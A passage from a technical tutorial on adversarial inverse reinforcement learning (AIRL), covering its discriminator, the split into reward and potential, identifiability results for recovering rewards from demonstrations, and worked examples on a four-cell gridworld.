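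Finn and co-authors proved that training this classifier amounts to maximum entropy IRL. The value of Z that minimises the classification error is a sampling estimate of the true normalising constant, which is the hardest part of maximum entropy IRL to compute in a large environment. With that Z, the gradient for the reward equals the gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood. A policy trained on log D − log(1 − D) maximises reward plus entropy.

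The argument was purely theoretical, and when Fu and colleagues implemented the method, it learned very little on all but the simplest of four tasks. They blame the high variance that comes from working with whole trajectories. The estimate of Z weights each trajectory by a ratio of probabilities, which is a product with one factor per step. If each factor is 10% too high, the weight after 100 steps is too high by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. The classifier also has few examples to learn from, because each trajectory counts as only one. Fifty demonstrations give it just fifty positive examples, and Fu and colleagues found that it easily overfitted the demonstrations.

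### One step at a time

AIRL applies the same formula to single steps. Its discriminator is

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) ),

where f is the function to be learned and π(a|s) is the learner's current probability of taking action a. A common action is not suspicious in itself, since the learner may take it often simply because its policy favours it. The discriminator therefore compares f with how often the learner takes the action anyway.

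The policy trains on the logit of this discriminator. Since 1 − D = π / (exp f + π), the odds D / (1 − D) are exp f / π, and

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) over the learner's own actions is the entropy of its policy, so the learner is solving the soft-optimal problem at temperature 1, with f as the reward. Suppose f is −0.136 for moving right from cell 3 of the four-cell row, and the learner currently makes that move half the time. Then D = 0.873 / (0.873 + 0.5) = 0.64, and the training reward is −0.136 + 0.693 = 0.557. As the learner moves right more often, the training reward shrinks, and it reaches zero when the probability of moving right is 0.873.

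Kang points out that the step-by-step formula is not the exact classifier for a single step, which would also have to account for how often each policy reaches the state. We can see the consequence by setting AIRL's D equal to the ideal discriminator ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π) and solving for f:

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s) ),

where ρ(s) is the discounted share of time a policy spends in state s. The learner's action probabilities have dropped out, but its state frequencies have not. For moving right in cell 4, the ideal f is 0.85 against a learner that moves at random and −0.71 against one that always moves right. An f saved halfway through training therefore still depends on the learner, as GAIL's reward does.

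### At the optimum, f is the advantage

Once the learner matches the expert, the state frequencies agree and the extra term vanishes. The discriminator can do no better than D = 1/2, which requires exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s). So

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A(s,a),

the advantage of the expert's soft-optimal policy. This needs two things to go right: the learner has to reach the expert's policy, and the discriminator's network has to be flexible enough to represent the answer.

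The learner's training reward, f − log π, is zero everywhere at this point, as flat as GAIL's. But in AIRL we can take f out of the discriminator, and f isn't flat.

According to *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the imitation software library, the expert must be stochastic. This is because log π_E in the formula is minus infinity for any action the expert never takes, so training can keep lowering f without ever reaching that value.

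Kang also notes that f contains no more information than the expert's action probabilities. In a small problem like the four-cell row, counting how often the expert takes each action in each cell and taking logarithms could give the same numbers. Economists have used a method of this kind since 1993. Adversarial training is useful in large environments, where most states appear at most once and counting doesn't work.

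### Why an advantage is a poor reward to carry elsewhere

Rawat and Rust call log π a trivial estimator of the reward. It always fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but it generally differs from the true reward and gives wrong predictions when the transition probabilities change.

The derivation of GAIL showed that using log π_E as the reward gives V = 0 in every state and π_E as the policy. This holds for any transition probabilities, so a learner trained on the expert's advantage reproduces the expert's action probabilities in every environment with the same states and actions, however much the effects of those actions have changed. Training on the advantage is therefore a more complicated way to do behavioural cloning.

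Suppose the "right" action in the four-cell row now moves the agent left and the "left" action moves it right. A learner trained on the true reward would swap its actions and spend 49% of its discounted time in cell 4, as the expert did. A learner trained on the advantage would keep choosing "right" with probability 0.64 to 0.87, move towards the left wall, and spend less than 1% of its discounted time in cell 4.

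The advantage is also misleading. Its highest value in the row is −0.14, for moving right from cell 3. Moving right in cell 4 earns the actual reward but has an advantage of only −0.30, lower than the −0.21 for moving right from cell 2. This is because the advantage measures how much better an action is than the alternatives in the same cell. In cell 4, the expert loses little by moving away and coming back, so neither action is much better than the other.

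### Splitting f into a reward and a potential

To get at the reward itself, Fu and colleagues restrict the form of f:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

AIRL uses two networks, g and h, in place of one. The reward network g takes only the current state as input. The network h also takes a single state, but f applies it to the states before and after each move, in the same pattern as potential shaping. Ideally, g learns what the expert wants, and h learns everything that comes from planning ahead in this particular environment.

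In a deterministic environment with a state-only true reward r(s), this form fits exactly. Each action leads to one next state s′, so Q(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s′), and

A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Setting g = r and h = V therefore reproduces the advantage. It remains to show that nothing else does, apart from adding constants. Let δ = g − r and Δ = h − V be the errors in the two networks. If f equals the advantage on every possible move, then subtracting one equation from the other leaves

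δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0.

Take two moves that start in the same state and end in different ones. The first two terms are the same for both moves, so Δ must be equal at the two destinations. In the four-cell row, the moves from cell 1 end in cells 1 and 2, those from cell 2 end in cells 1 and 3, and those from cell 3 end in cells 2 and 4. So Δ is the same in all four cells. (Fu and colleagues call the general requirement decomposability, and it fails in some environments.) If Δ is a constant K everywhere, the equation gives δ = (1 − γ)K. Written in terms of the shift in the reward:

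g(s) = r(s) + C and h(s) = V(s) + C/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, raising g by 0.5 and h by 5 in every cell changes f by 0.5 + 4.5 − 5 = 0, so the discriminator can't detect the change. Fu and colleagues state the result with two unspecified constants, and Kang's version of the proof shows how the constants are related.

For the four-cell row with C = 0, the three functions are:

| Cell | f for moving right | f for moving left | g | h |
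|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | −1.02 | 0 | 10.23 |
| 2 | −0.21 | −1.66 | 0 | 10.87 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −2.06 | 0 | 11.84 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −1.35 | 1 | 13.01 |

The move right from cell 3 provides a quick check. With the rounded values in the table, f = 0 + 0.9 × 13.01 − 11.84 ≈ −0.13. With unrounded values, f is −0.136, and exp(−0.136) = 0.87, which is the expert's probability of making that move.

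The split can isolate the reward only because g depends on the state alone. If g may also depend on the action, then for any h we can set g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s) and get the same f. With h = 0, for instance, g is the whole advantage, so the split has separated nothing. People still use this looser form. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, fits a separate AIRL model to each cluster of consumers, lets the reward term depend on the action, and acknowledges that the split does not determine a unique reward.

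Anyone using AIRL to inspect a reward also has to save the right function. In the `imitation` library, `reward_train` returns f, the network with its shaping terms, and `reward_test` returns g, the network without them.

### The algorithm and what its gradient does

Training follows the same loop as GAIL, with three changes. The samples are triples (s, a, s′), because f depends on the next state. The discriminator update trains g and h together. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D) instead of −log(1 − D). Any reinforcement learning method can do the policy update; Fu and colleagues used TRPO for the continuous tasks.

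Ishihara (2026), in *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference*, writes out the gradient for the discriminator update in a convenient form. For any parameter of g or h, it is

the expert's average of (1 − D)∇f, minus the learner's average of D∇f,

where ∇f is the change in f per unit change in the parameter. A demonstrated move pushes f up, and pushes harder the less expert-like the discriminator currently rates it. A move by the learner pushes f down, and pushes harder the more expert-like it looks.

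Suppose g and h start at zero in the four-cell row and the learner moves at random. Then D = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3 for every move. Demonstrated moves push g up with weight 1/3, and the learner's moves push it down with weight 2/3. Weighting these by the time each policy spends in each cell gives gradients for g of −0.20, −0.13, −0.06 and +0.06. The first update therefore gives cell 4 the highest value of g, though it might not with a different learner.

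Ishihara's own controller does not use this split. It builds f from the same fuzzy rules as the policy and has no h, because the goal is to learn good speed control for a simulated vehicle, and an f that approximates an advantage is enough for that. Sharing parameters between f and the policy made training more stable and much shorter than the usual alternation between discriminator and policy.

### How the discriminator's gradient relates to maximum entropy IRL

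Fu and colleagues argue that AIRL's discriminator update is a maximum entropy IRL update in disguise. The gradient of the maximum entropy log-likelihood is

the expert's average of ∇f, minus the average of ∇f under the soft-optimal policy for the current f.

Computing the second average is the compute-intensive planning step of the older loop. We can compare the two gradients by collecting the terms in AIRL's that contain D. AIRL's gradient is then the same expert average of ∇f as above, minus the average of 2D∇f over an equal mixture of expert and learner moves.

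Now multiply the top and bottom of 2D by ρ_π(s), the learner's frequency of being in state s. With the shorthand p̂(s,a) = ρ_π(s) exp f(s,a), this gives

2D = p̂ / ( ½p̂ + ½ρ_π ).

This has the form of an importance weight, the ratio of a target distribution to the sampling distribution. Weighting samples by this ratio lets us estimate averages under the target, which here is p̂. AIRL therefore subtracts an estimate of the average of ∇f under p̂, whereas maximum entropy IRL subtracts the average under the soft-optimal policy.

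The two agree if p̂ equals the soft-optimal policy's visit frequencies. Fu and colleagues obtain this equality by assuming that the learner's policy is already optimal for the current f. This assumption fails during ordinary training because the policy gets only a limited update before f changes again.

Kang's more careful version assumes that the actual mixture of expert and learner samples matches the denominator of the weight, and that p̂ matches the soft-optimal frequencies. The second assumption can fail even when the learner is optimal. If f were the true reward in the four-cell row, exp f would be 1 for both actions in cell 3, while the optimal learner's probabilities there are 0.87 and 0.13. For p̂ to match, exp f must also be a set of action probabilities, as it is when f is an advantage.

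The argument shows that the correct solution, where the learner's policy matches the expert's and f is the expert's advantage, is a fixed point of the algorithm. It doesn't show that each earlier update is a maximum entropy IRL step, or that training will converge to this solution.

### What f means when outcomes are uncertain

In a stochastic environment, the same action can lead to different next states. The advantage averages over these states, so it depends only on s and a, while f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) also depends on the next state s′. Fu and colleagues suggest reading f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

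Suppose an action with no immediate reward starts from a state with value 8 and leads with equal chance to a state with value 10 or one with value 6. The expected next value is 8, so with γ = 0.9 the advantage is 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8. If g and h are the true reward and value function, f is 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1 when the next state has value 10 and 0.9 × 6 − 8 = −2.6 when it has value 6. These average to −0.8, the same as the advantage.

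However, training does not optimize that average. If the learner already matches the expert, both take this action with probability exp(−0.8) = 0.45. The discriminator then gives D = 0.86 after a lucky landing and 0.14 after an unlucky one, although luck is no evidence of who made the move. It would classify better with D close to 0.5 in both cases, and making h flatter than the true value function moves D in that direction. Changing h also disturbs g, so the correct reward and value function no longer give the discriminator its lowest loss.

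Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its average over the next states predicted by a learned model of the environment. f can then equal the advantage again, up to errors in the model. Recovering the reward from f requires a further condition on the transition probabilities.

### Two experiments from the 2017 paper

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small environments where they could compare the learned reward with the true one. Each environment had 16 states, 4 actions and a randomly drawn transition matrix. The agent always started in state 1. Any action taken in state 0 earned a reward of 1, and actions in all other states earned 0. The learned functions were tables, and soft value iteration, an exact planning method, replaced TRPO.

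With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to an additive constant. With a g that could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. Under a newly drawn transition matrix, planning with the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while planning with the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random. This is roughly what one would expect, because an advantage reproduces the action probabilities from the old environment, which are close to arbitrary in the new one.

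This is good evidence that the split works as derived, although Fu and colleagues show the match between true and recovered rewards only in a picture and don't report a measured error. The setting was also favourable, with tables instead of neural networks and a true reward that depended only on the state. The derivation for g covers only the case where each action has a single certain outcome, and the paper doesn't state whether that was true here.

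The second experiment tested whether AIRL's extra structure makes it worse at plain imitation. Each method got 50 demonstrations from an expert trained with TRPO on the true reward. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better. "Whole-trajectory version" is the method of Finn et al.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory version | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
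| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, g(s,a) | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, g(s) | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL with a state-action g and GAIL perform about equally well. GAIL scores higher on Ant, AIRL scores higher on Pendulum and HalfCheetah, and both nearly match the expert on Swimmer. Fu and colleagues took this as evidence against the belief that recovering a reward is wasteful when the only goal is imitation. The whole-trajectory version scores far lower on every task except Pendulum, and on Swimmer it does barely better than a random policy, which scores −11.5.

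The version of AIRL that matched GAIL lets g depend on the action as well as the state, so the derivation doesn't justify treating g as the true reward. Restricting g to the state, as the derivation requires, lowered the score only a little on Pendulum and Swimmer but by about half on HalfCheetah. All of these scores come from the original environment, so they can't be used to check whether g is correct. Fu and colleagues tested that separately by changing a maze and disabling two of the Ant's legs.

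## How much of the reward the demonstrations can determine

AIRL can separate a reward from a potential only because it restricts the reward network to the current state. Without some extra assumption or data, no algorithm could do this, however many demonstrations it had. Suppose the observer knows the expert's exact action probabilities in every state, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature (1, as before). The observer still can't tell how much of the expert's preference for an action comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

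### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards remain possible. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and pick any function v of the state. By their Theorem 1, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal and has v as its soft value function:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

To check this, we can substitute the reward into the soft-optimal equations and guess that V = v, which gives Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). The action probabilities sum to 1, so the log-sum-exp of these Q values is v(s) + log 1 = v(s), and the guess is consistent. It is also the only solution, because each round of computing V shrinks any error by a factor of γ. Cao and colleagues prove this step differently, by looking at the states where another solution would lie furthest above and below v. The resulting policy is exp(Q − V) = π. Conversely,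 any reward with policy π and value function v must have this form, because the formula is the equation for the policy, solved for r.

In the four-cell row, setting v to 0 gives the advantage, and setting it to the true soft values gives the true reward. We could also set v to 20 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. The reward for moving right out of cell 1 is then 19.55, and the reward for moving left into it from cell 2 is −19.66. This makes cell 1 look like the most important place in the row, but an expert with this reward moves exactly as before.

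In any environment, as in the four-cell row, the number of free values equals the number of states. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free, one for each value of v. A grid of 100 cells with four moves has 400 unknown rewards and 300 observed numbers, which leaves 100 free. Each additional action adds 100 equations and 100 unknowns, so 100 values stay free.

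Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002. Researchers already knew that potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. The new part of the theorem is that potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward when the expert is soft-optimal and the environment is fixed.

This ambiguity is harmless when comparing policies in the original environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all compatible rewards give the same difference in performance between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Even log π is therefore enough to rank policies there. The exact reward matters when the environment changes, or when someone reads the reward to learn what the expert is pursuing.

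### A second expert or a deadline

One remedy is to observe two experts who share a reward but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. Theorem 1 then gives two expressions for the same reward:

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′).

There is one such equation for every state and action, so nk equations constrain the 2n unknown values of v₁ and v₂. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if two functions w₁ and w₂ can satisfy

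w₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ P₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ P₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′)

for every state and action only when at least one of them is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that a shared reward exists at all.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this definition into a test that a computer can run. They put the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ in one matrix and show that the data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held on a 100-cell grid where a move becomes a random step to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. The recovered reward, which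 could depend on the action, matched the true one up to a constant.

The test requires accurate transition probabilities, since small errors can change a matrix's rank. For estimated transitions, Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version that requires the matrix to be far enough from losing rank. Finding the second expert is harder, because it must have the same reward as the first and be soft-optimal in its own environment. A trained policy moved to a new environment doesn't qualify unless it adapts to the change.

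Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot influence. A bonus for sunny days would never affect the agent's decisions, so its behaviour cannot reveal the bonus. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable whose next value depends only on its own previous value. In their simulated grid with changing wind, experts beyond the fourth added no information. The reward recovered from four experts was still wrong, but it was good enough to train an optimal policy for a new distribution of wind, so a reward that passes a transfer test can still mislead someone who inspects it.

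A deadline can replace the second expert. Suppose each episode lasts a fixed number of steps and the reward does not change over time. With one step left, the expert cares only about the immediate reward and any known payoff at the end. With many steps left, it also cares about where its actions lead. Comparing its policies at different times separates the immediate reward from the value of reaching later states. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that this can determine the reward up to a constant in deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to stochastic ones.

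Their conditions concern what the agent can do within T steps. Full access means that there is a time step at which the agent could be in any state. Full action rank means that different action sequences produce n linearly independent vectors of discounted time spent in each state. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, and that T is at least d + 1. In the four-cell row, an expert starting in cell 1 can push against the wall to stay there and can reach cell 4 in three moves, so a four-step episode is long enough. However, the observer has to estimate a separate policy for each time step, which takes many episodes, and the expert has to know the deadline and plan for it.

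### A known reward for one action

Economists usually fix the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its payoff is part of the model. Kang gives the proof that this is sufficient. For the anchor action a*, the soft-optimal equations become

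V(s) = r(s,a*) − log π(a*|s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a*) V(s′).

Everything in this equation except V is known, and it has one solution. Theorem 1 then gives the rewards of all the other actions.

Suppose we know that the reward for moving left is 0 in cells 1 to 3 of the row and 1 in cell 4. Moving left in cell 1 leaves the agent in place, so V(1) = 1.023 + 0.9 V(1), and V(1) = 10.23. Moving left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, so V(2) = 1.66 + 0.9 × 10.23 = 10.87. The same calculation gives 11.84 for cell 3 and 13.01 for cell 4, which are the correct soft values. The reward for moving right in cell 4 is then −0.30 + 13.01 − 0.9 × 13.01 = 1.00.

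Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. The anchor doesn't affect how well the model fits behaviour, but the recovered reward can be wrong if the assumed known reward is wrong. If we assume that moving left has a reward of 0 in every cell, including cell 4, the same calculation gives a reward of 0.9 for moving right from cell 3, 0.9 for moving right in cell 4, and 0 for everything else. The expert then seems to be rewarded for moving right at the end of the row, when it is actually rewarded for being in cell 4. Both rewards predict the same action probabilities, so we can't detect the mistake from the demonstrations.

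### A reward that depends only on the state

AIRL instead assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues support this choice with two theorems. Theorem 5.1 applies when the environment is decomposable and IRL has found a state-only reward r′ that gives the same soft-optimal policy as the true state-only reward r. In that case, r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, which means that it gives the same optimal policy as r under any transition probabilities.

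The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same policy differ by shaping:

r′(s) − r(s) = γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so Fu and colleagues conclude that all states reachable in one step from s must have the same Φ, much as in the argument for g and h. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Links also carry through chains, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. In such an environment, Φ is the same everywhere, so r′ equals r plus a constant.

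### A ring of four cells

If we join the two ends of the row and remove the walls, cell 4 is next to cell 1 and every move now changes the agent's cell. The reward is still 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. From cells 1 and 3, the expert moves to cell 4 with probability 0.71 and to cell 2 with probability 0.29. From cells 2 and 4, it moves either way with equal probability.

Adding 0.9 to the reward of each odd cell and −1 to the reward of each even cell doesn't change the expert's behaviour. An agent that starts in an odd cell collects an extra 0.9, then 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and so on, and these cancel in pairs. An agent that starts in an even cell loses 1 at once, and the extra rewards after that cancel. The extra total therefore depends only on the starting cell, so no choice of actions can change it.

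| Cell | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The expert's goal, cell 4, now has a lower reward than either of its neighbours. AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards doesn't exclude the altered reward, because both rewards are state-only. Any two numbers would work in place of 0.9 and −1, because the agent always alternates between odd and even cells. Demonstrations can show that cell 4 is worth 1 more than cell 2, and that cells 1 and 3 are worth the same, but not how the reward of an odd cell compares with that of an even one. A second expert with a different discount factor doesn't help, and neither does a deadline, because the agent still alternates.

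The ring fails the decomposability condition. Cells 2 and 4 are linked because both can follow cell 1, and cells 1 and 3 are linked because both can follow cell 2, but nothing links the two pairs. A larger grid also fails if every available move leads to a neighbouring cell, and the undetermined part of the reward then forms a checkerboard.

A wall between cells 4 and 1 turns the ring back into the row and solves the problem. The agent can now stay in cell 1 or cell 4 by pushing against the wall, so it no longer has to alternate between odd and even cells. Cell 1 can lead to cell 1 or cell 2, which links an odd cell to an even one. The altered reward would also visibly change the expert's behaviour. The probability of moving right would fall from 0.64 to 0.17 in cell 1 and from 0.74 to 0.39 in cell 4, because the expert would no longer gain by staying in cell 4.

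### The role of actions

Cao and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues don't state precisely what role actions play in decomposability. Suppose the agent has only one action, which can move it at random from any state to any other. All states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so we can't infer anything about its reward from its behaviour.

The same problem can arise with two actions. Suppose there are three states and, from any state, the first action leads to state 2 while the second leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal chance. All three states are linked. Adding 0, 1 and 2 to the rewards of states 1, 2 and 3 gives both actions an average extra reward of 1, so the expert has no reason to change its behaviour.

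Their corrected condition is that constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action. It is necessary and sufficient for behaviour to determine a state-only reward up to a constant. The three-state example fails the condition because the function with values 0, 1 and 2 has an expected next value that doesn't depend on the action. If the state includes weather that the agent can't affect, the condition also fails, because the same is true of any function of the weather. If transitions are deterministic, or if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states, the condition reduces to decomposability. Rolland and colleagues found that the same condition determines whether a reward that may depend on the action can be recovered from two experts in the same environment with different discount factors.

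Kang adds a requirement about coverage. If the agent can never return to its starting room, no move ends there, so the room's reward can take any value without affecting the agent's decisions, though AIRL may still assign the room a reward.

### When the true reward depends on the action

Conversely, Fu and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.2 that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. In their proof, an agent repeatedly moves from a central state to A or B and back. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A shaped reward gives the same amounts one step earlier, when the agent chooses the action that leads to A or B, and produces the same behaviour. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent with the shaped reward keeps choosing the old action and ends up in B.

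This theorem also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, but many experts don't have such rewards. For example, if a robot is penalized for the energy it uses, its reward depends on its actions.

Suppose the expert in the four-cell row gets a reward of 1 in cell 4 but loses 0.9 every time it tries to move right. It then behaves exactly like an expert with a state-only reward of 0, −1, −0.1 and −0.1 for cells 1 to 4. Because the row is deterministic and decomposable, an ideal AIRL run would recover this state-only reward, up to a constant. Cell 1 would have the highest reward, and nothing would indicate that the expert likes cell 4.

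Demonstrations can sometimes refute the state-only assumption. Cao and colleagues give a system of equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward explains the policy. In the row, this requires the log-odds of moving right rather than left in cells 1 and 3 to have the same sum as those in cells 2 and 4. This check detects a penalty for moving right that applies only in cell 1, but not one that is equal in all four cells.

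### How other kinds of data compare

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what various kinds of data would leave undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. This creates a further ambiguity when outcomes are uncertain, because a reward that is always 0 has the same effect on behaviour as one that is 5 or −5 with equal chance.

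| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A soft-optimal policy, known in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Demonstrations from that policy | The same, and the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach |
| A strictly optimal policy | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The total reward of each complete trajectory | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states, and unreachable transitions |
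| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Impossible transitions and the scale of the reward, and in some environments more |

In a comparison, a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. Error-free comparisons show only which trajectory has the higher total reward, but if the person errs more often when the totals are close, the error rate also shows how large the difference is. This advantage depends on the errors following an exact, known formula and on the person judging each pair many times, so the advantage will be smaller in real comparisons.

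Demonstrations narrow down the reward less than comparisons of fragments do, because an expert's choice always reflects everything that might follow, while a comparison can be between two single transitions. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data narrows the possibilities further than either does alone when neither is strictly more informative than the other, although they find that most sources share similar ambiguities within a single environment.

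A reward learned from demonstrations may not transfer to a new environment. If the transition probabilities change for some action in some state, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average reward in the new environment. In the four-cell row, for instance, no demonstration could provide information about the reward for jumping from cell 1 to cell 4. If a new environment allows the jump, a reward network that takes the next state as input can only extrapolate. The result depends on the reward having the next state as an input, because a state-only reward gives the same value in cell 1 wherever the agent goes next.

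### When the expert is not soft-optimal

All the guarantees for demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert fail if the expert chooses its actions in some other way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes this general point, citing work on misspecification by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate from 2023 and 2026. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so IRL will always find a reward, but the agent may not be pursuing it.

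A state-only reward perfectly explains the behaviour of an agent that has no goal and presses "right" 80% of the time in every cell of the four-cell row. Relative to cell 1, the reward is 1.54 in cell 2, 0.15 in cell 3 and 1.69 in cell 4. An observer would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers cells 2 and 4, and more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting the mistake.

Some of the smaller errors in the assumptions do more harm than others. A wrong temperature does fairly little harm. Behaviour determines the reward divided by the temperature, so an observer who assumes a temperature of 1 when the true value is 2 recovers rewards half their true size but still ranks the cells correctly.

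Getting the discount factor wrong is worse. Behaviour depends on the discount factor multiplied by the value of the next state, so an observer who assumes too small a factor infers values that are too large. If the true factor is γ and the observer assumes γ′, the state-only reward that fits is

r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1) V(s), plus a constant.

In the row, an observer who assumes a discount factor γ of 0.5 instead of 0.9 recovers rewards of 0, 0.51, 1.29 and 3.22 for cells 1 to 4. Only one cell has a true reward, but the recovered reward rises smoothly towards the goal because it includes part of the soft value function. Assuming 0.99 gives 0, −0.06, −0.15 and 0.75, which is much closer to the truth. The predicted behaviour is perfect in both cases. AIRL users have to choose γ, but they rarely know the expert's discount factor unless the expert is a trained program.

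Rolland and colleagues' results also hold for other forms of randomness, as long as a strongly convex penalty replaces the entropy bonus. The observer still has to know which penalty applies, and they leave open whether allowing other penalties would describe real behaviour better.

### Finite data and choosing one reward

With limited data, the observer also has to estimate the expert's policy, and the probabilities of rare actions are the hardest to estimate. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time, 1,000 visits to a state contain about ten examples of it. The estimated probability could easily be off by a third, and because the reward formula uses its logarithm, that relative error carries over into the reward.

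*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) separates this statistical problem from the ambiguity. It first estimates the policy, then uses a least-squares criterion to select one of the rewards compatible with it. The paper states that this criterion selects a standard representative and doesn't reveal which compatible reward is the true one. It bounds the error in the selected reward when the demonstrations form one long trajectory, whose successive steps aren't independent. It also gives a version for unknown transition probabilities, where the error has separate parts for estimating the policy, approximating the transitions and solving the resulting equations step by step.

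*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lets the user make the selection. The user chooses weights for the actions in each state and specifies what the weighted average reward should be. An anchor action is the special case where one action has all the weight. The method, GenPQR, has two steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
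2. Use repeated regressions to find the one compatible reward that has the specified averages.

The choice of averages strongly affects what the reward looks like. If we require the two actions in each cell of the row to have an average reward of zero, the highest reward is 0.94, for moving right from cell 3. Moving right from cell 4 gets only 0.60, and a map of the average reward in each cell would be blank because every average is zero.

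GenPQR's error bound grows as the discount factor approaches 1, as the expert's rarest action becomes rarer, and as the demonstrations cover less of what the chosen weights require. In the basic case, the statistical part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns from a single anchor action. Both used the same policy, trained with AIRL, and ignored AIRL's own reward. With 200 trajectories and an anchor action that made up 16% of the moves, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. Both methods select a reward by assuming that the anchor action's reward is zero. This was true in the simulation, so these tests measure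 how well the methods estimate a reward when that assumption is correct.

Demonstrations alone can't determine the average reward in each state, so another test estimated it from a second sample that recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. The demonstrations were still needed because the second sample alone can't show which action earned which reward. With 5,000 trajectories in the second sample, combining the two gave an error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor action and demonstrations only.

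## Training the policy and the classifier, and recognising failed runs

An AIRL training run may fail to recover the reward even when the demonstrations and the environment make recovery possible. The theory describes runs that end with the learner matching the expert, but many runs never reach that point. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the alternating updates can fail to converge, collapse onto a narrow range of behaviour or settle at a poor solution.

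In the largest study of the practical choices, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks while varying over 50 settings. They scored each run by the policy's task performance, averaged over training, not by whether the learned reward was correct. Their best configuration leaves out both of AIRL's additions to the discriminator, the shaping term and the log π term. Anyone who wants to inspect the reward needs both, so the study's advice applies directly to imitation but only indirectly to reward recovery.

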